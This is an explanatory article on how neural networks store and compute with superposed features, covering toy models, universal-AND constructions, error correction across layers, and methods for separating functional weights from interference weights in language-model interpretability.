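# How neural network weights connect features in superposition, and how models handle the interference

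## The open question and the ideas behind it

Large language models seem to represent far more concepts than their internal vectors have dimensions. They fit the concepts in by giving them overlapping directions, so when one concept is active, the readings of others shift as well. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out which algorithms a trained neural network runs, has decent tools for finding these directions but much weaker ones for explaining how a network computes with them. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) posed two questions about this gap in *Gemma Scope*, a paper from Google DeepMind: "How are circuits connecting up superposed features represented in the weights?" and "How do models deal with the interference between features?"

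The two questions are the fifth item under "Deepening our understanding of SAEs", the first group in the paper's list of open problems. Neel Nanda, a co-author, wrote the list. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for finding feature directions, and the paper came with a large release of SAEs for Google's open Gemma 2 models.

### Features, superposition and interference

A feature is a property of the input that a model represents, such as the text being in French or mentioning a dog. In the usual picture, each feature has a direction in the space of the model's activations, which are the numbers a layer produces while processing an input. The activation vector is the sum of the active features' directions, each scaled by how strongly the feature is present. Taking the dot product of this vector with a feature's direction reads that feature back.

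A space of *m* dimensions has at most *m* mutually perpendicular directions. A model that represents more than *m* features must therefore let some of their directions overlap, which is called superposition. An active feature then adds unwanted signal, called interference, to the readout of any feature whose direction overlaps its own. Related ideas appeared earlier in compressed sensing and neuroscience, but *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gave the idea its present form and demonstrated superposition in small networks trained on artificial data.

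*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the subject, distinguishes superposition from neurons responding to several unrelated things, although people sometimes treat them as the same. For example, two features might lie on perpendicular directions, one per neuron. If we rotate the pair by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features, but the directions remain perpendicular, so the features don't interfere. The survey therefore defines superposition by the features' directions rather than by what each neuron responds to, and it also requires that some decoder can recover the features to within a stated error.

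Superposition is workable because features are sparse, meaning that only a few are active on any one input. Google DeepMind's public announcement of *Gemma Scope* (2024) gives the example of a model that will draw on relativity when the question is about Einstein and on eggs when the subject is omelettes, but probably not on relativity for omelettes.

In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, each token (a word or word fragment) has a running vector called the residual stream. Attention sublayers bring in information from earlier tokens, and MLP sublayers process each token separately through a wide layer of neurons. Both read from the residual stream and add their output to it, so features from many layers share the same limited space. A circuit is a set of features and the connections between them that together carry out a computation. The connections are in the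 weights, which stay fixed after training, while the activations change with every input.

### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues trained a network to squeeze a list of feature values *x* into a shorter vector and then recover them. The recovered values are

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

where the columns of W are the feature directions, b is a bias, and ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. With five features and two dimensions, the result depends on how often the features are on. If they are on most of the time, the network gives the two most important ones perpendicular directions and drops the other three. If they are rare and equally important, it keeps all five and spaces their directions evenly, 72 degrees apart, as a regular pentagon.

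If feature directions have unit length and each feature is either on or off, a feature's readout is the sum of the cosines of the angles between its direction and the direction of each active feature. The cosine of 72 degrees is 0.31 and that of 144 degrees is −0.81. The table gives the readouts for two inputs, before and after a ReLU with a bias of −0.31.

| Feature | Readout with 1 on | After bias and ReLU | Readout with 1 and 3 on | After bias and ReLU |
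|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| 3 | −0.81 | 0 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.81 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |

The scheme works when only feature 1 is active. The ReLU removes the two large negative errors without affecting the true signal. The bias removes the two small positive errors, but it also shrinks the true signal from 1 to 0.69. Rescaling easily corrects this, and the trained networks do adjust the lengths of their directions to compensate.

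When features 1 and 3 are on together, the output shows only feature 2, which is off. Features 1 and 3 each push the other down to 0.19, below the threshold, and both push up feature 2, which lies between them. A better threshold would not help much, because the two active directions add up to a vector of length 0.62 that points exactly along direction 2. If features can vary in strength, this vector is identical to the one for feature 2 at 62 percent strength, so no decoder could distinguish the two cases.

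The pentagon has the least total squared overlap possible for five unit directions in a plane. Shi and colleagues give a lower limit of *d*(*d* − *m*)/*m* for *d* unit directions in *m* dimensions, which is 7.5 in this case, and the pentagon's total is exactly 7.5.

Neighbouring features, such as 1 and 2, reinforce each other, so that pair comes out correctly, but five of the ten possible pairs fail. Thresholds work only while few features are active, so how much these failures matter depends on how often pairs occur. If each feature is on for 5 percent of inputs, independently of the rest, exactly one feature is on in about 20 percent of inputs, and a failing pair occurs in about 1 percent. If each feature is on for 50 percent of inputs, failing pairs are as common as single features, at 16 percent each, and half of all inputs have three or more features on.

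A language model has thousands of dimensions instead of two, so any two feature directions can overlap far less. But many more features are active at once, and the small amounts of interference between them add up. Separate theory covers the limits on how many superposed features a network can compute with, rather than just store.

### Storing connections and limiting errors

The two questions on Nanda's list are easy to confuse, and the pentagon helps separate them. Suppose a later layer must switch on some new feature whenever feature 1 is present. The simplest way is to use a neuron whose input weights point along direction 1. The neuron has two input weights, and their dot products with the five feature directions are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. The neuron therefore appears to be connected to every feature, although only its connection to feature 1 serves a purpose.

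The question about the weights is how to tell from numbers like these which connections form the circuit that carries out the computation, and how the network stores those connections across many neurons. The leftover connections are now called interference weights. The question about interference is what keeps them from disrupting the computation. In the toy network, the bias, the ReLU, the spacing of the directions and the rarity of the features together prevent this. Whether a language model relies on the same mechanisms, and how much on each, has to be tested empirically.

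Answering one question would not answer the other. A complete wiring diagram might not explain why errors don't pile up over dozens of layers, and measuring that the errors stay small would not show which weights form which circuit. The answers still constrain each other, because the same overlaps between features blur the wiring diagram and produce the errors.

### The attempt behind the citation

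Nanda had already tried to answer the question about the weights by studying a real model. The item cites this work as "Nanda et al., 2023b", a series of five posts called *Fact Finding* that began on 23 December 2023. In it, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) tried to explain at the level of neurons how a language model recalls facts. They studied how Pythia 2.8B, an open model, gets from the names of 1,500 athletes to the sport each one plays: baseball, basketball or American football.

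By disabling components and checking what still worked, the team narrowed the lookup down to five MLP layers with about 50,000 neurons in total. These layers recalled the sport with 86 percent accuracy on a filtered set of names. Their input is little more than the sum of the first name's vector and the surname's vector. That sum is not enough to find the answer, since "Michael Jordan" and "Tim Duncan" should both lead to basketball without "Michael Duncan" doing so, and so the neurons must somewhere compute a logical AND of the two names.

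Google DeepMind's third post in the series tests two accounts of how they do it. In the simpler one, "single-step detokenization", each neuron responds to a handful of full names and outputs everything the model has stored about each. Every athlete's name activates many such neurons, so the correct facts reinforce one another and the errors average out. If this were right, the five layers would not need each other's output, but cutting the paths between them hurt performance significantly. The same neurons should also matter for every fact about a person, but for nine facts about Michael Jordan, the effects of removing individual neurons were mostly close to uncorrelated from one fact to another.

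The other account, "hash and lookup", is that early layers scramble each name into a nearly unique code and later layers look the code up. Pure scrambling doesn't depend on sport, so a simple classifier trained on the early layers' activations should have done no better than chance, with accuracy rising abruptly in later layers. Instead, accuracy rose fairly smoothly, with a larger step between layers 4 and 5. The team concluded that the strong version was false and that a weaker one, in which the early layers do some scrambling and some lookup, was plausible but very hard to falsify. They found one neuron that separated baseball players from the rest quite well, but said they had "mostly failed" at the ambitious version of the goal.

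In its fourth post, the Google DeepMind team explains the failure by suggesting that memorising facts may be the wrong place to look for circuits. A circuit explanation needs meaningful intermediate steps, and a pure memorisation task has none, because no general property of a name helps to predict the sport. The argument is fairly convincing, and it limits what the failure proves. The team chose facts because they expected heavy superposition there, but this also gave them a task with almost no structure to recover. A computation that follows general rules could be just as superposed and still be easier to interpret.

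Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, still described the mechanisms of fact storage as unclear, and built fact-storing MLPs instead of dissecting trained ones. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbian Memories*, then gave a formula that writes facts into an MLP's weights without any training, at the best rate that information theory allows. So there is now at least one fully understood way for an MLP to store a dense table of facts, but these results don't establish whether Pythia's five layers use it.

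### Why a dictionary of features is not enough

The tool that Gemma Scope supplies works on activations. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite an activation vector *x* as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. It has an encoder and a decoder:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

The encoder produces a long list of numbers f(x), almost all of them zero, and the decoder uses these to weight the columns of W_dec and rebuild *x*. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the number of non-zero entries. In Gemma Scope the function σ is a JumpReLU, which passes a value unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. Lieberum and colleagues call the learned units latents and reserve "feature" for whatever the model represents, because a latent may not match a true feature.

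The release contains more than 400 sparse autoencoders with over 30 million latents in total. They cover every layer and sublayer of the Gemma 2 models with about 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, and a few layers of the model with about 27 billion. Each autoencoder has between about 16,000 and about a million latents.

However good such a dictionary is, it does not show how the latents are connected. Thousands of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, sit between a latent before an MLP layer and a latent after it. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, illustrate the problem using a latent for Polish surnames. An experiment on one input may show that this latent helps to activate a later one. It does not show whether English surnames would do the same, or whether the Polish latent would have any effect on a different input, because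 the strength of the connection depends on the state of the neurons in between. Averaging over many inputs does not solve the problem, since it loses the information about what happened on each of them.

The dictionary is not much more useful for understanding interference. It gives the angles between latents, but the error that reaches a later computation depends on the directions that the later weights read, which may differ from the dictionary's, and on which features tend to be active together. The autoencoder's thresholds, which are not part of Gemma, remove small stray signals to produce a clean list of latents. This shows that such cleaning is possible, but not how Gemma does it.

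*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides reverse engineering into three steps: break the network into parts, work out what the parts do and how they interact, and test the result. A list of latents belongs to the first step and covers only the activations.

Nanda's list has a related entry under a different heading, on scalable circuit analysis. It asks whether transcoders could find circuits that depend on the weights alone and not on a particular input. A transcoder has the same two equations as a sparse autoencoder but a different target. It takes the input of an MLP layer and learns to predict that layer's output, so it can stand in for the whole layer. Its latents replace the tangle of neurons, and the influence of one latent on another in a later layer, along the direct path through the residual stream, becomes a simple product:

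influence = (activation of the earlier latent) × (its decoder direction · the later latent's encoder direction)

The dot product is a fixed number computed from the weights, so only the activation varies with the input. Dunefsky and colleagues applied the same method to the model's token embeddings, the vectors with which each token enters the residual stream. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, the tokens with the strongest direct connection to one latent included "owsky", "zyk" and "kowski". From these tokens, they could identify the latent as a detector for Polish surnames without looking at any text that activated it.

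Gemma Scope includes one suite of transcoders, for the 2B model. Replacing the MLP layers with these transcoders raised the model's prediction error more than inserting equally sparse autoencoders at the MLP outputs did. Dunefsky and colleagues had found the reverse on GPT-2 small. The fixed dot products also contain interference, as in the pentagon. A transcoder has far more latents than the residual stream has dimensions, so even unrelated latents will usually have a nonzero connection.

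## How a network can compute with overlapping features

The pentagon network only stores features, since its five outputs are meant to equal its five inputs. A language model also has to derive new features from old ones, such as "French text that mentions a dog" from "French" and "dog". Computation in superposition means that a network computes more of these new features than it has neurons, from inputs that are themselves in superposition. This is harder than storage because the new features have to share neurons and their inputs already contain interference.

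### Computing every AND at once

The standard example is a task called universal-AND. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) uses it to show that a network can compute with overlapping features. The task is to compute the logical AND of every pair of features, where each feature is either on or off and only a few are on at a time. Let *m* now stand for the number of features and *n* for the number of neurons. The obvious solution uses one neuron per pair, with the output ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), which is 1 if both features are on and 0 otherwise. For 1,000 features, that takes 499,500 neurons.

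Hänni and colleagues use far fewer neurons. They connect each neuron to a random subset of the features, with weights of 1 and a bias of −1, so the neuron stays at zero unless at least two features in its subset are on. One neuron's output can't identify which pair is on, because any pair in its subset will activate it. But any given pair appears in many neurons' subsets, alongside different features each time, so averaging those neurons' outputs recovers the AND of that pair.

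For example, suppose there are 1,000 features and 10,000 neurons, and each feature is connected to each neuron with probability 0.1. About 100 neurons are then connected to both features in any given pair. If both features are on and nothing else is, all 100 neurons output 1, so their average is 1. If only one of the two is on, together with some unrelated feature, about a tenth of the 100 neurons are also connected to the unrelated feature, and the average is about 0.1. A threshold of 0.5 separates the two cases, so the 10,000 neurons can compute about half a million ANDs, one for each pair.

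The connection probability must be high enough that each pair of features shares enough neurons to average over, but low enough that unrelated features don't interfere too often. Hänni and colleagues set it to (log *m*)²/√*n*, which gives each pair about (log *m*)⁴ shared neurons. For a fixed number of active features and a fixed error, the number of neurons needed then grows only as a power of log *m*.

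An error of at most ε means that each AND has a fixed readout vector whose dot product with the activations is within ε of the right answer on every input. Requiring only that a threshold separate "on" from "off" would be too weak, because the two sets of readings could be arbitrarily close together, and a later layer might then be unable to combine the feature with others.

So far each feature has had its own input line. If the inputs are superposed, each neuron has to read the features in its subset through overlapping directions, and it picks up interference from all of them. The paper gives two figures for how many neurons this takes. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the abstract gives *m*^(2/3), while the theorem for a single layer gives √*m*. For a million features, those are 10,000 and 1,000 neurons.

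A rough estimate agrees with the abstract's figure for this construction. If the input space also has *n* dimensions, each neuron reads about *m*/√*n* features, with an error of around 1/√*n* per feature. Errors with random signs add up to about √*m*/*n*^(3/4), which is below 1 only if *n* is greater than *m*^(2/3).

But neither figure is a hard limit on the task. Hänni and colleagues also show that a layer with random weights, in which every neuron takes input from every feature, contains all the ANDs too, for any *m* up to a fixed power of *n*. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) finds that a layer's capacity for such ANDs is exponential in the ratio of its width to the number of active features, and that computing an AND directly uses no capacity beyond what is needed to recover its inputs. However, the wrong bias cuts the tolerable number of features from *m* to the fourth root of *m*.

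If an untrained layer with random weights already contains the AND of every pair of features, then finding an AND in a trained model's activations is weak evidence that the model uses it. Hänni and colleagues raise the same doubt about the latents of sparse autoencoders, some of which may not correspond to anything that later layers use.

### How many functions fit

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved that computing features takes far more neurons than storing them. A network with *n* neurons can store exponentially many features but can compute at most a constant times *n*²/log *n*.

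The proof is a counting argument. Suppose we could make a network compute any list of ANDs just by changing its weights. Different lists need different weights, so the weights must contain enough information to distinguish the lists. With 10,000 features there are about 50 million pairs, and picking out one of them takes 25.6 bits. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 neurons has a million weights. At 8 bits each, they hold 8 million bits, which is enough for about 310,000 ANDs. A better activation function or wiring scheme would not raise this limit, because the proof does not depend on either. A version of the proof still holds if the network makes mistakes on a fixed share of inputs, as long as that share is below half.

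Universal-AND seems to break this bound, but it is one fixed function, so there is no list to specify. By the same counting argument, its weights need to contain almost no information, and can even be random. This is a better explanation than Adler and Shavit's, which is that the original version of the construction kept its inputs and outputs out of superposition. Their lower bound doesn't depend on whether inputs or outputs are superposed.

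The missing information is in the readout vectors. Each AND has its own, and they sit outside the network, so the neuron count doesn't include them. If the next layer has to act on 310,000 particular ANDs, its weights must specify which ones, and the bound applies again. Shi and colleagues make a similar distinction between representing all the outputs and computing the requested ones. A language model needs particular functions, so the roughly quadratic limit is the relevant one.

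Adler and Shavit also describe a network that comes close to the limit, using O(√*m*′ log *m*′) neurons for *m*′ chosen ANDs. It gives each AND its own random set of neurons and connects both inputs to the whole set, so every neuron in the set computes the same AND. The next layer averages over the set, and a threshold removes interference from overlapping sets. This works when each input feeds only a few ANDs. Inputs that feed many get their own reusable sets instead, as in universal-AND. The main weakness is that the number of neurons grows exponentially with the number of features that are on at once.

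The threshold removes the errors completely, so any number of these stages can be chained together. Hänni and colleagues instead insert a separate error-correcting layer between computing layers. This layer reads each feature, writes +1 or −1 into a small random set of neurons, and rounds every neuron to the nearest whole number, which removes any error smaller than a third. Their scheme handles about *n*^1.5 features per layer of *n* neurons. For 4,000 neurons, that is about 250,000 features, whereas *n*² would be 16 million.

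Some evidence suggests that language models correct errors too. Hänni and colleagues cite, as weak evidence, earlier experiments on GPT-2 small in which slightly shifting an activation vector barely changed the output, as one would expect if later layers removed small errors. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) reports that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim more recently perturbed the activations of large language models and found signs of error correction specific to individual features.

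### Errors that return in later layers

An AND takes one step, but most interesting circuits take several, and errors are much harder to contain over several layers. Suppose a network with *D* neurons per layer has to run *T* small circuits that each need *d* neurons per layer, with at most *z* circuits active on any input. If *Td* is greater than *D*, the circuits have to share neurons.

In the first layer, the error is small. Active circuits leak some signal into inactive ones that share their neurons, with a typical error of √(*zd*/*D*). The larger error starts in layer 2. An inactive circuit's activations should be zero, but its weights still process the leaked signal as if it were a real input, and the results flow back into the active circuits through shared neurons. Each contribution is small, but it can come from any of the *T* circuits, most of which are inactive. A toy model with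 one layer of computation therefore doesn't have the largest source of error.

With no protection, the error would grow by a factor of about √(*Td*/*D*) per layer. That factor is above 1 whenever the circuits share neurons, so the noise would soon drown the signal. A construction from 2025 limits the damage in three ways:

- It copies each neuron of a small circuit onto several neurons of the large network and averages the copies.
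- It allows any two small-circuit neurons from different circuits to share at most one large neuron, so only one of the copies can be corrupted by a given neighbour.
- It requires inactive circuits to ignore small inputs, which a ReLU with a negative bias can achieve. Neurons that serve only inactive circuits then stay at zero, and noise can spread only through the few neurons in use.

The typical error in an active circuit is then about √(*zTd*²/*D*²) at layer 2, and its square grows in proportion to depth instead of exponentially. Requiring even the worst errors to stay below the signal gives a limit on the number of circuits, leaving out logarithms and constants:

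T ≈ D²/(z²d²)

With *D* = 4,000, *d* = 10 and *z* = 4, this comes to 16,000,000/1,600, or 10,000 circuits. Built separately, those circuits would need 100,000 neurons per layer, 25 times as many as the network has, but only a million weights per layer, compared with the network's 16 million. So the scheme saves neurons by using more weights, much as Adler and Shavit's bound would suggest.

The figure of 10,000 is optimistic. At that number, the error formula gives a typical error of 0.5 at layer 2, half the size of the signal, and the error keeps growing in later layers. In practice the limit was much lower. To test the scheme, its developers set the weights of a network with 1,000 neurons per layer by hand. They packed in 557 circuits of four neurons each, while the formula gives a limit of 62,500 with one circuit active at a time. Each circuit rotated a two-dimensional vector by its own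 angle in every layer, but only when a separate on/off signal was on.

With up to three circuits active, the average circuit did better than a constant guess for three of the five rotations. The worst circuits did much worse. With one circuit active, every circuit worked for at least two rotations, but with three active, at least one circuit failed on the first rotation. The network passed each on/off signal through a step function that removed errors below 0.25. Once the noise in an inactive circuit exceeded that threshold, the circuit partly switched on and activated more neurons, which let through more noise. The error formulas were accurate up to this point, then increasingly underestimated the error.

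The scheme did work when *T*(*d*/*D*)² was below about 0.004. If the same threshold applied to the network with 4,000 neurons per layer, it would allow 640 circuits instead of 10,000, or only 1.6 times as many circuit neurons as real ones. Better error correction could allow more circuits. Still, the experiment is a good reason not to assume that a language model runs vast numbers of independent circuits just because it can store vast numbers of features. Facts may take up less of the network than rotations, since looking one up may take fewer steps, and facts with the same answer can share neurons.

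### What training finds

All of these networks have hand-designed weights, and gradient descent might find a different solution. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) looked in small trained networks for feature channels, their name for the sets of shared neurons in the earlier construction. One network had 16 inputs, 16 hidden neurons and one output. The inputs were divided into eight pairs, and the network learned to detect whether both inputs in at least one pair were on.

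The trained weights looked random until the team put the two inputs of each pair side by side and kept only the neurons with a positive effect on the output. The weights of the two inputs were then almost identical. For example, inputs 3 and 11 formed a pair and had positive weights to the same six neurons, while inputs 3 and 4, which belonged to different pairs, shared only two. Neurons with a negative effect on the output helped cancel the resulting false signals.

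This structure was clear enough that the team could recover the whole formula from the first layer's weights, without running the network. They matched each input with the one whose weights, ignoring signs, correlated most strongly with its own. Given enough training data, this almost always found every pair.

This experiment is weaker as evidence for computation in superposition, however, because eight ANDs in 16 neurons don't require any superposition. The network spread them across neurons anyway. In harder tests with 16, 32 or 64 hidden neurons, errors began to appear when the number of ANDs reached the number of neurons, which is the point where superposition would have needed to start helping.

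Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained networks on universal-AND, the task of computing the AND of every pair of inputs. A typical network had 1,000 neurons to compute 4,950 pairs from 100 inputs, three of which were on at a time. The inputs and outputs were not superposed, so the test isolates the effect of having fewer neurons than pairs. In the trained networks, every neuron reads every input rather than a sparse random subset. Each weight is roughly 0.1 or −0.25, in a seemingly random pattern.

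For any pair of inputs, the neurons then fall into four groups. Group A has the higher weight for both inputs, group B1 only for the first, group B2 only for the second, and group C for neither. The table gives the output of a neuron in each group, with a bias of 0.05 and no other inputs on.

| Inputs on | A | B1 | B2 | C | 4(A + C − B1 − B2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
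| First only | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second only | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The combination in the last column is exactly the AND. Other active inputs add noise, but every neuron contributes to every AND, so the noise averages over many more neurons than in the sparse construction. Newgas estimates that the variance of the error is about *s*²/*n* with *s* inputs on, which improves on the sparse version as long as *s* is small compared with √*n*. With about ten or more active inputs, training tended to produce cruder solutions, especially when there were few neurons. In one, the network approximated the AND by adding the two inputs and multiplying the sum by 0.4.

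Freezing the first layer at random values produced a similar pattern of readouts, and the two-valued weights reduced the error only by a constant factor. The readouts therefore do much of the computation, as the counting argument would predict. The dense solution may also depend on having a single layer. In preliminary experiments, small networks spread their circuits over many neurons when the inputs were clean, but used sparser connections when the inputs contained noise like that in a deeper network. If this finding holds up, the sparse constructions may be a better guide to language models than Newgas's result suggests.

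The most disputed case is a toy model that Braun and colleagues introduced in 2025. It takes 100 inputs between −1 and 1, most of which are zero, and must output the ReLU of each one using 50 neurons. A naive network would compute the ReLU of 50 inputs perfectly and ignore the rest, giving an average squared error of 0.083 per active input. The trained model had a lower error, so it seemed to be computing 100 functions with 50 neurons.

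*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues, 2026) traced the gain to a flaw in the setup. The model passed its inputs through a random embedding whose directions overlapped slightly, which in effect changed the training target from ReLU(x) to ReLU(x) + Mx. The matrix M mixes a little of every other input into each label. A network can lower its error by reproducing part of this mixture, without computing any extra ReLUs.

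When Bhagat and colleagues set M to zero, the trained network no longer beat the naive one on sparse inputs. To test whether the mixing only helps training find a solution that would work without it, they trained a network with M and then fine-tuned it on clean labels. Its error immediately returned to the naive level. The gain also grew with the size of M, up to a point. This is strong evidence that the gain comes from M, but they could not fully explain the trained weights, since a network they built from M alone beat the naive network but not the trained one.

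Training might still find computation in superposition. Squared error puts little pressure on a network to stop neglecting half of its inputs. In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) trained a version of the same model on the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large mistakes much more heavily. Heimersheim had also worked on the critique.

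The new network gave each input a codeword, a small set of neurons that respond to it, and decoded the overlapping codewords with a linear readout. Besides the codewords, three numbers were enough to describe its weights: one value for neurons in the codeword, one for neurons outside it, and a scale for the readout. When the two researchers replaced the learned codewords with ones of their own design, the loss rose by only 10 to 20%. So gradient descent can find such a solution if doing so lowers the loss, at least in a network with one hidden layer, where errors can't carry into later layers.

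## Telling functional weights from interference

Researchers knew what each of the toy networks above was supposed to compute, so they could check which weights served that purpose. We don't have this knowledge for a language model. To find its circuits in the weights, we first have to calculate how strongly each feature connects to every other, and then work out which connections do anything useful.

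The strength of a connection is easy to calculate when one feature affects another directly through the residual stream, as with the dot products that Dunefsky and colleagues used to identify the Polish surname detector. This strength is called a virtual weight because the model doesn't store it, and it has to be calculated by multiplying the weight matrices between the two features. It is much harder to work out which virtual weights matter.

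### Why perfect features are not enough

Suppose two layers each represent five features in two dimensions, using the pentagon from the first section. The first layer's features are labeled 1 to 5 and the second layer's A to E, with A pointing the same way as 1, B as 2, and so on. The computation needs only one connection, from 1 to A, with a strength of 1. The simplest weight matrix that provides it reads along direction 1 and writes along direction A. The table shows the resulting virtual weights.

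| From | To A | To B | To C | To D | To E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.10 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.10 |
| 3 | −0.81 | −0.25 | 0.65 | 0.65 | −0.25 |
| 4 | −0.81 | −0.25 | 0.65 | 0.65 | −0.25 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 0.10 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.10 |

Each entry is the source's overlap with feature 1 multiplied by the target's overlap with feature A. None of the 25 is zero, and feature 3 seems to activate feature C quite strongly. We know all ten directions exactly here, so a better sparse autoencoder wouldn't help.

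Chris Olah named this problem weight superposition in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023). Olah imagined a set of "ideal weights" that would connect the features if each had its own dimension. Each ideal weight contributes a small matrix like the one above, and the model's actual weight matrix is roughly their sum:

W ≈ Σ W*ᵢⱼ (uᵢ ⊗ vⱼ)

Here W*ᵢⱼ is the ideal weight from feature *i* to feature *j*, and uᵢ ⊗ vⱼ is the matrix that reads along feature *i*'s direction and writes along feature *j*'s. Two contributions interfere if both their sources and their targets overlap. Interference can sometimes help. If the computation also needed a connection from 3 to C, the first circuit would already supply 0.65 of it.

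Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, later gave an example in which the sum is wrong. Two features each have to be multiplied by two, but they share one dimension, so the model points them in opposite directions. One weight of 2 then doubles both features. Adding the two circuits would give a weight of 4, twice the correct value. Olah et al. suggest that circuits may sometimes combine more like a maximum than a sum. This is a problem for any method that tries to recover the ideal weights by treating the real ones as a sum of separate circuits, including some of the parameter decomposition methods in the next section.

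### Two definitions of an interference weight

Olah and colleagues propose two main definitions of interference. Under the first, interference is the difference between the observed virtual weight and the ideal one. Under the second, a virtual weight is functional if removing it raises the model's loss (its average prediction error), and interference if the loss falls or stays the same.

The two definitions can conflict. If an ideal weight is 1 and the observed weight is 0.7, the missing 0.3 is interference under the first definition, but the whole weight is functional under the second because removing it would damage the model. The second definition is easier to apply to a language model, since nobody knows the ideal weights.

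One experiment compared the two kinds of weight in the toy network of Elhage and colleagues, using 100 features in 20 dimensions, with each feature on for 2 percent of inputs. Because this network only copies its inputs, just 100 of its 10,000 virtual weights are functional, one for each feature. The network was trained twice from different random seeds, and one set of virtual weights was plotted against the other. The functional weights were clearly positive in both networks, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. The task fixes the functional weights, but the interference depends on how the features happen to be arranged in each network.

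In this network, the functional weights are also larger, so a size cutoff would find most of them. Anthropic's earlier work on a one-layer language model suggested that a cutoff would work less well in real models. For a feature that responded to base64, a way of encoding data as text, the apparently real and apparently spurious weights overlapped in size.

Olah and colleagues reproduced this overlap by training a second network on a more complicated task than copying its inputs. It had to compute ReLU(Ax + v), where A is a sparse random matrix, with 128 features in 16 dimensions. In some versions of this setup, both seeds learned the same arrangement of features, so even their interference weights agreed and the comparison was useless. The version they chose avoided this, but only if they stopped training before the network had fully converged.

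Correlations between features make a weight's size an even less reliable sign of whether it is functional. Another of their experiments used two groups of 100 features, and features from different groups were never on together. The weights between the groups varied more than those within them and included some very large negative ones. Interference between two features doesn't increase the loss if they never occur together, so training doesn't keep it small.

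Testing every weight by removing it would avoid these problems, but this takes too much compute for large models. With 30 million latents, there are hundreds of trillions of pairs to test.

### Scoring connections by what fires together

Measuring how often a connection is used takes less compute. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Circuit Tracing* (2025) with a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its latents reads from one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later layers. In an 18-layer research model, they looked at a latent that promotes the names of games. Many of its largest virtual weights led to latents with no obvious connection to games.

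They then multiplied each virtual weight V by a measure of how much the two latents fire together. If *a* is the source's activation and *b* is the target's, the two scores are:

- Expected residual attribution (ERA): V × E[*a*, counted only when *b* > 0]
- Target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA): V × E[*ab*] / E[*b*]

E is the average over a large sample of text. TWERA gives more weight to cases where the target fires strongly, because weak activations often have no clear meaning. Many more of the game latent's connections made sense when ranked by TWERA. A link to a latent for ultimate frisbee stayed near the top, while many unrelated concepts dropped out.

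Ameisen and colleagues also checked 1,000 latents on about 150 million tokens. Even among the largest one-millionth of weights, a significant share of the positive weights connected latents that never fired together in this sample. They consider this suggestive but not conclusive, because a larger sample might have included text that used those connections.

TWERA scores have two weaknesses. Some tiny virtual weights score high because their latents often fire together, so the ranking partly reflects which concepts occur in the same text. More seriously, the scores miss inhibition. If one latent reliably switches another off, the two never fire together, so the connection scores zero.

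Some evidence suggests that TWERA picks out connections that matter. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Goel, Kauvar and Turner describe two latents that both fire on the word "green" and promote similar words. Measured by TWERA, one connects mainly to latents for hexadecimal colour codes and the other to latents for naming colours. When asked the colour of grass, the model changed its answer only if they suppressed the second latent.

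They then assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking latents, only one of which could change the model's answer to a given prompt, and Claude Opus 4.7 had to guess which one. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing averages 0.5, it scored 0.457 when it saw only the text that most strongly activated each latent, and 0.381 when it also saw the TWERA-ranked connections. Seeing the connections improved its score modestly, but the test was small.

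Ameisen and colleagues mostly avoided the problem by studying one prompt at a time. Their largest transcoder for the 18-layer model has 10 million latents, but only about 88 are active on a typical token. An attribution graph shows only the active latents and how much each contributes to the others, so it leaves out connections between inactive latents. Olah and colleagues later said that avoiding interference weights was the main reason for studying these graphs. However, each graph covers only one prompt, and it may still contain interference, since the effect of one active latent on another may serve no purpose.

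Studying weights on one kind of text is a compromise between studying them on a single prompt and on all possible text. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, Ameisen and colleagues kept only the latents that were active on at least 10 of 10,000 two-digit addition problems. Most of the remaining virtual weights between these latents were interpretable. For example, latents for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 promoted answers ending in 5.

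### Every connection in a one-layer transformer

The most direct test so far is by Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. They trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters on English text and code. They then replaced its MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 latents and calculated all the virtual weights between input tokens, positions, latents and output tokens, including those that pass through attention, about 331 million in total. Together with a correction for the transcoder's errors, these weights reproduce the original model exactly.

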